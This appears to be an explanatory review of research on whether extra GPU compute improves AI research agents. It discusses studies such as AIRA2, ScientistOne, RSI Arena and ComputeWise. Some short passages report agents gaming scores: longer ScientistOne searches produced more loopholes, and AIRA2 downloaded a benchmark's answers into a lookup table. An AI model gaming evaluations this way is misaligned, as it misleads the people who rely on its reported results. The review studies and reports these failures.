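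In one variant of AIRA2, eight workers each had a GPU but no shared population. Each worker started every solution from scratch, with no memory of earlier attempts, and the controlling program entered the best solution found. After 3 hours, the average score was 54.7, compared with 41.3 for one GPU. But according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, progress levelled off after about nine hours, near the score that a single GPU with a population eventually reached.

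They conclude that this set-up effectively wastes seven GPUs, which is too harsh for the first nine hours. Eight GPUs reached about the same score in nine hours as one GPU did in three days, and both used 72 GPU-hours. The waste comes later. From 24 hours to 72, the separate workers used another 384 GPU-hours and gained 1.2 points.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for such plateaus. If the quality of independent attempts follows a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100 about 2.5, so ten times as many attempts add only one standard deviation. Sharing results between attempts can raise the average, because later attempts start from better work.

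The study's data show how much this can matter. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula puts the best of 100 at about 82. Teams of ten that shared notes averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which puts the best of ten teams at about 92. Both options use 100 agents for the same time. The measured advantage was somewhat larger than the formula predicts, and the teams won on 10 of the study's 12 tasks.

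An example from AIRA2 shows how workers can build on earlier attempts, which they couldn't do if each started from scratch. In a competition to predict magnetic interactions inside molecules, one worker added a second prediction task to a model and the score fell. A later worker saw in the log that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and won a bronze medal. Another worker then combined this solution with a way of preparing the data from a much weaker one, and the combination reached gold.

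Too much sharing between agents can also make results worse. Wang and colleagues found that a single team of 100 agents did worse than ten separate teams of ten on all four tasks they tried it on. They point to earlier research in which large groups settled on one solution and stopped exploring. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results while optimising GPU programs did worse than independent agents in at least one case. Sharing worked best when the agents also had specialised roles.

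Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) noticed that a long run tends to keep refining the ideas it began with. So in *Fork-and-Flush*, they made four copies of the agent's files at set points, gave each copy to an agent with an empty conversation history, and continued with whichever did best. On 13 tasks, with equal spending on the model, this scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs. On the 11 tasks where they tested the two parts of the method separately, copying the files alone scored 0.57 and clearing the history alone scored 0.55, compared with 0.71 for both together.

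### Unreliable scores cancel the gain from eight GPUs

In another variant of AIRA2, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, as many earlier research agents did. With eight GPUs, the average rank after 24 hours was 56.8, the same as with one GPU and hidden evaluation. After another 48 hours, it was 56.3.

One cause is bugs. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers. The function could not match them, so it returned an error of zero, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on this score will treat a mediocre solution as unbeatable. Under AIRA2's selection rule, with a population of ten, the next free worker would receive that solution 45% of the time.

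Luck inflates the highest score even when the code is correct. If 100 solutions are equally good and random error shifts each measured score by about one point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. With 1,000 solutions, it will be about 3.2 points too high. Adding GPUs therefore increases the inflation, because more GPUs produce more solutions. Letting agents pick their own validation data makes it worse, because some will happen to pick easy examples. A fixed test prevents only this last problem, by scoring every solution on the same examples.

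Earlier researchers had also seen long searches get worse with time, and they blamed overfitting, in which solutions become too closely tailored to the data that guides the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was noisy scoring. With hidden evaluation, results kept improving for 72 hours. Using the fresh 10% instead of the search data to choose the final solution also made little difference. If overfitting were serious, choosing with the fresh data should have led to clearly better solutions.

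This is good evidence that evaluation matters, but it doesn't show which part of the method is responsible for the effect, because the variant changed who computed the scores, whether the data split stayed the same, and whether the agents could see the answers. The size of the effect is also slightly unclear. The paper's text gives 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, while the published averages differ by 15.0 and 19.7. By either measure, reliable scoring improved results about as much as going from one GPU to eight.

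### Nine hundred experiments in eight hours

Returns can shrink quickly on a narrower task, as they did in SkyPilot's 16-GPU run of autoresearch, though this is a single run reported by a vendor. Claude Code submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, and about 700 gave valid results. The run cost about $260 in GPU time and $9 in model calls.

| Experiments | What the agent mainly changed | Best score |
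|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Batch size, optimiser and other settings | 1.003 → 0.981 |
| 200–420 | Width of the model | 0.981 → 0.977 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.977 → 0.975 |
| 560–700 | Optimiser again | 0.975 → 0.974 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of settings | Almost no change |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments. By SkyPilot's estimate, one GPU runs about ten experiments an hour, so it could have run 200 in about 20 hours. The later gains are small and may not be real. SkyPilot recorded the 0.975 result on one of the run's three faster GPUs, where identical settings score about 0.005 better, so the gain in the third row may come entirely from the hardware. The 0.001 gain in the fourth row is within the range that Gao and colleagues attribute to chance on a similar task.

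*Autonomous ML research loop with Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026), from another vendor, reports 198 autoresearch experiments in 24 hours and an improvement of 2.3%, compared with 2.9% in SkyPilot's run. At that pace, the experiments probably ran one at a time. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have started from different scores, but the similar results fit the pattern in SkyPilot's record, where hundreds more experiments added little after the first couple of hundred.

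### Longer searches or more of them

Two further studies varied the amount of search rather than the number of GPUs. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's research system on five optimisation problems from computer systems. The system explores several branches at once. In each round, an agent on every branch can submit several versions of its solution for scoring. The best two branches continue, and new branches based on them replace the rest. The standard search has five branches, five rounds and up to four versions per agent per round, so it can score up to 100 versions.

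More search made little difference on three of the problems. On a fourth, most of the larger searches improved the score by about 13%, whatever their shape. Only the score for scheduling database transactions kept rising as Meng and colleagues added branches, from 3,636 with five to 4,255 with 20.

Meng and colleagues conclude that adding branches is the most efficient way to use more search on problems with many possible strategies, but their comparison doesn't hold the total number of scored versions fixed. Three of their searches did share a limit of 200 versions. Of these, letting each agent work for longer, by doubling its versions, scored highest on the scheduling problem at 4,348. Doubling the branches gave 4,082 and doubling the rounds gave 3,831. All three are single runs, and Meng and colleagues call the results "directional rather than definitive". The standard search scored between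 3,636 and 3,906 over three runs, so doubling the rounds may not have helped.

Letting agents work for longer also led to more cheating. On a problem about arranging data tables, a later audit flagged almost none of the solutions for gaming the score when the search allowed 100 versions, about half at 200, and about 70% at 500. Meng and colleagues excluded the rule-breaking solutions from the scores above. Wider searches had fewer violations, probably because each agent had less time to find and refine a loophole.

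The second study, *From Search to Research* (Deng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 50 ideas for predicting share prices in China. The agents had to turn each idea into a factor, a formula that ranks shares. They tested their factors on prices up to June 2024, and a separate program then scored the factors on the following two years, which the agents never saw. The score combined investment performance with faithfulness to the original idea.

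All nine models scored higher after ten rounds of work than after three. Claude Opus 5 rose from 75.5 to 92.5 and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 65.4 to 83.4, so Flash with ten rounds beat Opus with three. The weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from 13.9 to 33.5 by the sixth round and then stopped improving. The agents could not tune their factors to the later prices used for scoring, which makes these gains more convincing than gains on the agents' own test data would be.

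Deng and colleagues also compared one search of ten rounds with five separate searches of two rounds each. The five short searches scored 5 to 6.4 points higher for all three models. In AIRA2, by contrast, separate workers stalled. The difference is probably due to the size of the budget. With only ten rounds in total, a poor first idea can spoil the whole search, so trying several works better. AIRA2's separate workers also did well in the first few hours, but they fell behind later, when the other workers had a large stock of good solutions to build on.

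*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided fixed token budgets among one to ten attempts. Splitting the budget helped only when each attempt still had enough tokens to make progress, and newer models generally gained less from it.

### What scored tasks can show about open-ended research

An automatic score makes extra experiments easy to use. A program can run 900 of them and keep the best one without anyone having to understand why it worked. An agent writing a paper has no such score. It has to judge which results matter and whether they support its claim, and extra experiments give it more to judge. This may be part of the reason the papers Codex wrote with H100s in Zhang and colleagues' study were no better.

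ScientistOne gives some support to this explanation. Meng and colleagues compared it with four other systems that used the same language model to solve the same five problems and write papers about them. They describe the solutions as close in quality, but the papers' average ratings from an AI reviewer ranged from 1.9 to 4.5 out of ten. The reviewer's most frequent complaints were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that were too narrow. More GPUs would help with these problems only if the agent decided to run the missing experiments.

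A longer search can also drift away from the question it was meant to answer. In the factor-mining study, investment performance improved between the third round and the tenth for all nine models, but for eight of them the factors became less faithful to the idea the agent was supposed to test. A trader might still be happy with a profitable formula that no longer tests the hypothesis, but for a researcher the experiment has failed.

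The same problem affects AIRA2 on tasks closer to research. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran it on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent machine-learning papers, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they checked the code by hand, they found problems with five of those results. On a set of questions about company finances, for example, the agent had downloaded the correct answers and built a table to look them up. The other six improvements were real, including four on predicting molecular properties, where the error was 8% to 29% lower than the published records. The team attributes these six to skilled tuning and combining of known methods rather than fundamentally new ones.

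The results on extra GPUs should therefore carry over best to research that resembles these tasks. Deng and colleagues expect more search to help where feedback is informative, work accumulates, agents can improve it in small steps, and someone else does the final evaluation. Writing faster code and much of model tuning fit that description. Deng and colleagues expect different patterns where feedback is slow, experiments are expensive, or the evaluation is ambiguous.

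## Spending and results across agents and systems

Agents that write papers have no automatic score to improve, so reviewers have to judge whether extra compute helps. The best evidence that it does comes from The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that turns a machine-learning topic into a finished paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report "a strong correlation" between the compute used for a paper and its quality. They set the amount of compute themselves, which makes the result more informative than a comparison of agents that happened to use different amounts. However, they varied the number of experiments rather than the number of GPUs and tested only three research ideas.

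### More experiments per paper

The AI Scientist runs its experiments in four stages. It gets a prototype working, tunes the settings, carries out the main research plan, and changes or removes one component at a time to see which ones matter. Each stage is a search over "nodes". At each node, a language model plans an experiment and writes the code, the code runs for up to an hour, and another model checks the charts. The system then repairs failed nodes or builds on promising ones, and the next stage starts from the best node.

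Yamada and colleagues compared budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, split equally between the third and fourth (final) stages. For each idea, they saved the results of a third stage with 16 nodes. For smaller budgets, they used only the first two, four or eight of those nodes, picked the best one, and ran the fourth stage from it with the same number of nodes. This is a good design because all the budgets share the same beginning, so a lucky start can't favour the larger ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code in every run.

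Bigger budgets led to higher review scores. The paper shows the gain only in a chart and doesn't state its size or test whether it could be due to chance. The chart's error bars are probably too short. At each budget, the system wrote two papers on each of the three ideas, and an AI reviewer scored each paper five times. The error bars treat these 30 scores as independent, but five reviews of the same paper are less informative than one review each of five papers. If the reviews of each paper always agreed, the true standard error would be about 2.2 times (the square root of five) the one shown. The experiments used only two image collections, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces, so the result may not hold for other kinds of research.

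Each extra node adds both language model use and computer time, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more language model reasoning from the benefit of running more code. The range of budgets is also narrower than it looks, because all the generated papers also used nodes in the first two stages. Those stages had 16 or 20 nodes each in the study's comparison of language models. If they had 16 each here, the smallest total was 36 nodes and the largest was 64, less than twice as many.

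#### What the automated reviewer can detect

The reviewer is o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and it reads only the manuscript. On conference papers from 2025, which are too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, so guessing would score about 50%. Human committees also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment where two committees judged the same submissions.

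Despite their equal scores, the AI reviewer and the human committees made opposite kinds of error. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The human committees accepted only 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected, but turned down about half of those it had accepted. The AI reviewer's leniency is a concern here because a longer search gives the agent more results and charts to put in the paper, although a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly. This reviewer can't check the experiments behind those results, and scores in ResearchArena fell once Zhang and colleagues let reviewers do so. The AI Scientist result is therefore good evidence that more experiments make a paper look better, but weaker evidence that they improve the research.

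#### Selecting the best papers

More compute can also improve an agent's best paper by letting it produce more candidates. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. People had chosen among 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups to find those three. The team points out that the system would have written the same papers without this filtering, at a greater total cost. But producing more papers helps only if someone can find the good ones, which here took human judgement.

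### More findings are not necessarily better findings

The output of two other systems reportedly rises roughly in proportion to compute, but in both cases output is the number of findings, not a score for a finished piece of research.

Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, analyses scientific datasets that people give it. In each cycle, it hands up to ten tasks to agents that analyse data or search the literature, and uses their results to choose the next tasks. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked academic collaborators to assess the output after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. They report that valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles, which would mean that later cycles were as productive as earlier ones.

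Another of the collaborators' estimates suggests diminishing returns. They judged that the findings from 20 cycles would have taken them 6.1 months to produce, only about twice their estimate for five cycles. That works out to about 0.6 months of work per cycle for the first five and 0.2 months per cycle for the next 15.

The paper also has its own estimate of 4.1 months, which is even weaker evidence about returns. It assumes that a person needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. An average run reads 1,500 papers and does 166 analyses, which would take a person 707 hours, or about four months. Because the estimate only counts papers read and analyses done, it would rise with compute even if Kosmos discovered nothing.

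More findings also mean more mistakes for people to catch. Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79% of them accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted the results. Mitchener and colleagues ran Kosmos for 35 cycles on a dataset of proteins from brain cells and found that the report from cycle 8 was more coherent than the one from cycle 35. They had to decide on the story themselves, so they rewrote the titles and summaries of the earlier findings by hand, then had Kosmos write a final report using the evidence from all 35 cycles. The extra cycles may still have supplied useful evidence.

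A Kosmos run consists of about 200 agent tasks, and nobody varied the number of GPUs. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied experiment compute more directly and reported a near-linear relationship between resources and valuable discoveries. Their system starts from a published method that people have already reproduced, proposes changes to it, and tests the most promising ones. They ran a separate copy on each of 16 GPUs. In over 20,000 GPU-hours, the system generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 succeeded. That is about one success for every 52 tests, or every 950 GPU-hours.

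With a success rate that low, one would expect a near-linear relationship even if extra compute did nothing to improve the agent's ideas. If each test has a 2% chance of success, twice as many GPUs can run twice as many tests and will find about twice as many successes, though the average success may be no better. Counting successes also treats large and small gains alike. One of the system's main results raised the accuracy of a method for finding which agent caused a failure from 17% to 47%, while another sped up a language model by only 1.9%.

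Three human experts also checked DeepScientist's outputs and filtered out hallucinations. A much larger system would give them much more to check. Weng and colleagues describe validation and filtering as the new bottleneck.

### Ten agents with the same budget

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of whether agents that use more GPU time do better work. It gave ten agents the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Each agent had six days to train it into the best assistant it could, with up to 1,000 GPU-hours for training and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

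Huang and colleagues then scored the ten assistants in two ways. In blind comparisons, people asked a question and voted for the better of two answers. The resulting ratings are adjusted for answer length and formatting, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The second measure, benchmark progress, compares each assistant with the assistant NVIDIA made from the same base model. On each benchmark, 0% means no better than the base model and 100% means as good as NVIDIA's assistant. An agent's overall progress is its median over 12 benchmarks.

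| Agent | GPU-hours | Model calls | Benchmark progress | Human rating | Rank by GPU-hours | Rank by rating | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | $288 | 76% | 1,095 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | $299 | 47% | 1,038 | 9 | 2 | 49 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | $53 | 42% | 1,025 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | $45 | 52% | 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | $16 | 57% | 1,002 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
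| Kimi K3 | 666 | $51 | 35% | 982 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | $7 | 41% | 981 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | $127 | 45% | 938 | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | $49 | 32% | 934 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | $116 | 41% | 887 | 2 | 10 | 64 |

The squared differences add up to 200. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n agents with squared differences d², the formula is:

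ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 1,200/990 = −0.21

The same calculation for benchmark progress gives a sum of 166 and a correlation of −0.01. Gemini and DeepSeek both round to 41%, but Gemini ranks higher because their individual benchmark scores give 41.2% for Gemini and 40.8% for DeepSeek.

#### What ten agents can reveal

Ten agents are too few for either correlation to mean much by itself. Huang and colleagues note that with this sample size, a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For the correlation with human ratings, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to +0.5. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

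Removing a single agent can also change the sign of the correlation between GPU-hours used and human rating, which is +0.05 without DeepSeek and −0.33 without Gemini. The data rule out a very close positive relationship, but not a moderate one.

#### Nineteen GPU-hours and a thousand

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got similar results to Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with about a fiftieth of the GPU time. It stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours, when its assistant had correctly answered 59 of the 60 questions in Gemini's own test. Muse and DeepSeek each used about 1,000 GPU-hours, and people rated both of their assistants lower. Gemini's lead over Muse in these ratings is only 43 points, which could easily be chance, but its lead over DeepSeek is 94. On benchmark progress, all three are within about four points of one another.

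Neither measure captures a serious flaw in its assistant, which gave more harmful help on a test of harmful requests than any other agent's assistant, and much more than the base model. The task instructions included nothing about safety, and more training toward the same goals might not have fixed this.

The top-rated agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used 761 GPU-hours. It submitted the winning assistant after 43 hours, then kept training for days without replacing it. It spent about half of its GPU time on runs that retrained all of the model's weights, and submitted none of the results. The winning assistant therefore needed far fewer than 761 GPU-hours, although the agent had no way to predict which runs would be unnecessary.

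Grok 4.7, which came second, ran out of credit for model calls after 102 hours with almost 700 GPU-hours unused. A larger GPU allowance would not have helped it, but more credit might have. Astra also spent nearly all of its $300, so the two highest-rated agents were the two that spent the most on model calls. This only hints that an agent's thinking matters more than its GPU time, because spending on model calls had a correlation of just 0.27 with the final human rating across both stages of the study, and companies charge very different prices for their models.

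Some of the differences in GPU use had little to do with the agents' choices. MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview joined about two days late, and MiniMax decided that time was a tighter limit than GPU-hours. All ten agents also shared 64 GPUs, which could supply at most 9,216 GPU-hours in six days. Their allowances totaled 10,000 GPU-hours, so they could not all have used their full allowances.

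#### The second stage points the other way

In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it, with another 500 GPU-hours and $150 for model calls. Eight of the ten assistants improved their ratings relative to NVIDIA's, which took part in both rounds of voting. The four agents that used the most GPU-hours made the four largest gains. Across all ten, GPU-hours and the gain in rating have a rank correlation of +0.54, calculated from the study's tables.

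That is still below 0.65, and compute may not be the cause. Three of those four agents had finished the first stage in the bottom three places, so they had the most room to improve. Some of their low ratings may also have been bad luck that a second round of voting would correct. An agent's starting position has a correlation of 0.73 with its gain, which makes it a better predictor than GPU use.

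DeepSeek's results show how new information can matter more than GPU time. After 999 GPU-hours in the first stage, its assistant's typical answer was only 61 tokens long, and people rated the assistant last. After the agent saw the votes, the typical answer grew to 508 tokens, and the assistant gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's. The agent also used another 516 GPU-hours in the second stage, which may explain some of the improvement, but it had not discovered during the first 999 GPU-hours that people wanted fuller answers.

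### A thousand dollars a paper, or nine

Comparing whole systems by cost is even harder. Analemma's research system FARS reportedly cost $104,000 for about 100 papers, or $1,040 each. Zhang and colleagues put the average cost per paper for the three agents in ResearchArena at about $9. They had the same reviewer score both sets of papers from the manuscripts alone.

| System | Papers | Average score | Scores of 6 or more | Reviews that favour acceptance |
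|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 21% | 41% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 1% | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 10% | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 0% | 5% |

The reviewer gives scores but no decisions, so the figures in the last column come from Zhang and colleagues' reading of each review. Claude Code's lead of 0.39 points over FARS is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. FARS and Codex are too close to rank. FARS has a slightly higher average and more reviews that favour acceptance, but Codex has more papers that score at least 6.

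FARS differs from the other systems in much more than its budget, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra $1,000 per paper was useless. FARS is a closed system of several cooperating agents, whereas each ResearchArena paper came from a single off-the-shelf agent with short guidelines. The systems also used different language models and did not work from the same list of topics.

These differences could easily be large enough to hide a benefit from spending. Within ResearchArena, where the guidelines and topics were the same, Claude Code scored 1.21 points higher than Kimi Code, three times the gap between Claude Code and FARS. If FARS used weaker models, the extra money may have raised its score considerably without closing the gap, but if it used stronger models, the money may have raised it very little.

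The two costs may also cover different things. If the $9 covers only model calls and the $1,040 also covers GPUs, the comparison exaggerates the difference, though probably not by much. At the agents' average speeds, the 72 ResearchArena papers on GPU topics would have taken about 570 hours. Renting a GPU for those hours at $1 an hour would raise the average cost of all 117 papers from about $9 to $14.

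Dollars can be a poor measure of compute even within one system. Yamada and colleagues also tested an earlier version of The AI Scientist that starts from code written by people. With each of several language models, it worked from 51 ideas, nearly all its own, about diffusion models (a type of generative model) for simple two-dimensional data. The GPT-4o run cost about $300 and produced 16 papers with an average score of 2.81. The DeepSeek Coder run cost about $10 and produced 28 papers with an average score of 2.61. Much of the 30-fold difference in cost reflects the two models' prices rather than the amount of work they did.

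### Why voluntary spending can mislead

RSI Arena gave every agent the same limit and let each one decide how much to use. Comparing the amounts they used can't show the effect of giving an agent more, because the reasons an agent used more may also affect its score.

Suppose every extra 100 GPU-hours adds one point to any agent's score. A skilled agent reaches 60 points after 100 GPU-hours and stops because that score is high enough. A weaker agent has only 50 points after 100 GPU-hours, so it continues to 1,000 and finishes with 59. The weaker agent used ten times as much compute and still scored lower, even though the extra compute raised its score by nine points.

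The general version takes one equation. Let S be an agent's score, G the GPU-hours it uses, β the true benefit of each GPU-hour, and A everything else that affects the score, such as skill and luck. Then S = βG + A, and a straight line fitted to many agents' results has the slope:

β + cov(G, A) / var(G)

Here cov(G, A) measures how much GPU use and the other influences vary together, and var(G) measures how much GPU use varies. The slope equals the true benefit only if GPU use is uncorrelated with the other influences. The second term is negative if weaker agents keep working for longer, which makes compute look less useful than it is, and positive if agents continue because their search is going well, which makes compute look more useful than it is. These biases could explain why the study of 312 runs with a single agent found a correlation of +0.55, while RSI Arena found none. Including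 more agents would make such a correlation more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

Yamada and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the number of nodes themselves. The equivalent for RSI Arena would be to run the same agent many times with randomly assigned limits of, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 GPU-hours, then compare the runs by limit, regardless of how much they used. Suppose runs limited to 100 GPU-hours use all of them, while runs limited to 1,000 use 600 on average and score three points higher. Raising the limit by 900 GPU-hours then raises the score by three points, which is what someone deciding whether to buy more GPUs needs to know.

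Dividing the three points by the 500 extra GPU-hours used, which gives 0.6 points per 100, is valid only if the limit affects the score through the amount of compute used and in no other way. An agent told it has 1,000 GPU-hours may choose a more ambitious plan from the start, which could raise or lower its score regardless of how much it uses.

A less expensive test could use the existing runs. Huang and colleagues have released the versions that agents submitted during the runs, of which the platform accepted 81 in the first stage. Scoring each version and plotting the score against the GPU-hours used by then would compare each agent with itself, removing the effect of skill differences between agents. The results would still be somewhat biased, because several agents submitted a new version only when it did better on their own tests. Those tests were often narrow, and the smallest had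 eight prompts. Even so, six of the ten agents submitted their final version in the last 14 hours of the first stage, so most were still finding what they judged to be improvements after five days.

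## How agents use the GPUs they are given

An hour of GPU time costs the same whether the GPU runs a useful experiment, runs an unnecessary one or sits idle. In *ComputeWise*, a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, Pakhomov and colleagues gave nine research tasks to agents running eight different models. Only 52% of the GPU time went to work needed for the answer, while 22% went to unneeded work and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%.

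Better use of existing GPUs can therefore replace some extra hardware, but by a simple calculation the gain is equivalent to having at most about 1.9 times the hardware. The figure for everyday research may be much lower, because the benchmark consists of tasks on which agents had already wasted time.

### Replaying experiments instead of running them

ComputeWise uses a simulated GPU. When an agent launches a training run, the simulator replays a recording of the same run. An eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the original run's results. The agent needs realistic results because it uses them to decide what to run next.

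Every result is already recorded, so the right answer to each task is known, and the benchmark measures how long an agent takes to reach it. The score is that time divided by the time a careful schedule would take on the same GPUs, so a score of 2 means the agent took twice as long. The median score across 125 unaided runs was 1.44, and about a quarter of those runs scored 2 or more.

The simulator's timings are mostly realistic. Pakhomov and colleagues ran 194 of the jobs on real H200 GPUs, and all 14 decisions that depended on training speed came out the same. However, the simulator slows jobs too much when an agent puts two small ones on the same GPU. Each job kept 82% to 89% of its normal speed on real hardware, compared with 50% in the simulator. Correcting this on one task would lower the median score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 1.41 to 1.23.

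The choice of tasks matters more, because it means the 52% figure doesn't estimate how much GPU time agents waste in general. The team wrote 28 realistic research requests and kept nine. They dropped 12 because agents wasted too little time on them, and two more because a simple reminder fixed the problem.

### Nineteen hours for a four-hour answer

In one task, the agent has four GPUs and must decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. A candidate passes only if training takes at most 25% longer than with the existing optimizer and reaches a clearly lower prediction error after 1,000 steps. The agent can launch up to 50 training runs, five for each candidate and five for the existing optimizer.

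Eight of the nine candidates can be ruled out within half an hour of training. A careful engineer would stop them then and finish only the runs that still matter, which would take four hours in total. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end and got the right answer in 19 hours.

| | Careful schedule | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10 in full, the start of 8 more | 50 in full |
| GPU-hours of training | 15.4 | 70.6 |
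| Elapsed time | 4.0 hours | 19.0 hours |
| GPU-hours held | 16 | 76 |
| Share of GPU time busy | 97% | 93% |
| Share of GPU time on needed work | 97% | 20% |

Utilization, the share of time that GPUs are busy, is almost the same for the two schedules, but it includes time spent on unneeded runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept its GPUs busy 98% of the time in one attempt at this task and still took 18.1 hours. Across the benchmark, 24 runs had a utilization of at least 90%, and 16 of those took at least 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule.

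Even with 16 GPUs, an agent that did all 50 runs would need at least 4.4 hours, which is longer than the careful schedule takes with four GPUs.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Opus, because the careful schedule relies on knowing in advance which candidate will pass. Without that knowledge, the agent's score of 4.8 would be about 9% lower. An engineer might also start all five runs of every candidate, but would still need only 6.5 hours by stopping each one once its result was clear.

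People waste GPU time in similar ways. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a company's GPU cluster, in which successful training jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time when their error was already within 0.1% of its lowest value.

In everyday use, agents cancel a larger share of their jobs than people do. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied logs from a Harvard computing cluster in July 2026, when users running coding agents accounted for 42.7% of GPU-hours. Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. But they usually resubmitted a job after cancelling it, which suggests that many of these were trial runs to find mistakes, rather than healthy experiments stopped because their results were already clear.

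### One long job can leave the other GPUs idle

Most of the idle time in ComputeWise had a different cause. Three of the tasks require a complete table of results, so no job can be skipped. Two of these use the same 40 tests of ways to shrink a language model's key-value cache, the memory where it keeps the text it has already processed. The tests would take 9.0 hours if shared evenly among four GPUs, but the longest takes 8.1 hours, so it has to start within the first 0.9 hours to avoid leaving other GPUs idle while it finishes.

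The task description lists this long test 36th out of 40. Across the three tasks, agents started it after a median of 3.4 hours, so a typical run needed at least 11.5 hours to finish. The other GPUs ran out of work before the test ended. No file gives the test's length, but an agent could have identified the longest test by first trying each one on two examples, using almost no compute.

More GPUs make this problem worse. With the 38 tests and eight GPUs in the third table, even the best schedule takes 8.1 hours because it has to wait for the same long test. A ninth GPU would not shorten this. The best schedule leaves 17.6% of the GPU time idle at the end, while the agents left 41.7% idle.

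Slow work on CPUs can also leave GPUs idle. In a task about filtering training data, Opus completed the same 16 training runs in each of three attempts. The fastest attempt took 1.74 hours and the slowest took 3.68. In the slowest attempt, Opus prepared each dataset with a single CPU process, and all four GPUs were idle for two hours.

### Why reminders and a scheduler did not help

Pakhomov and colleagues tried giving the agent a hint to keep every GPU busy until all the runs had finished. They also tried a job scheduler, a program that starts waiting jobs as soon as GPUs are free.

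The hint and the scheduler both worked on simple lists of jobs. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to run 14 jobs of different lengths, it took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. The hint cut this to 1.02 and the scheduler to 1.08, though each figure comes from only two runs.

On the nine research tasks, the same remedies changed what the GPUs did without making much more of it useful. These are the combined results for Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, with needed work calculated as the remainder:

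| Share of GPU time | No help | Hint | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle while a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle with no job ready to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Busy with unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Busy with needed work | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

The hint to keep the GPUs busy until every training run had finished raised utilization from about 72% to 77%, but almost all of the increase was unneeded work. On the optimizer task, three of the six unaided agent runs launched fewer than 50 training runs, while all 12 agent runs with the hint or the scheduler launched at least 49. An agent given this hint has little reason to cancel a training run.

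A different sentence asked agents to finish as fast as they could, without mentioning the GPUs. The eight runs with a score had a median of 1.43, so this sentence doesn't seem to have helped much either. The team had kept only tasks on which both the hint and the scheduler left substantial waste for at least one Claude model, so these results don't show that reminders usually fail.

### Planning before the first job

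The remedy that worked was a planning harness, which makes the agent decide what each job is for before it runs anything. The agent writes down the rule it will use to make the decision, lists the jobs, and marks the early results that take little compute and could rule out a candidate. A program then starts the jobs, giving priority to those that could delay the finish, and resumes the agent when a result needs judging. If the agent rejects a candidate, the program cancels its remaining jobs.

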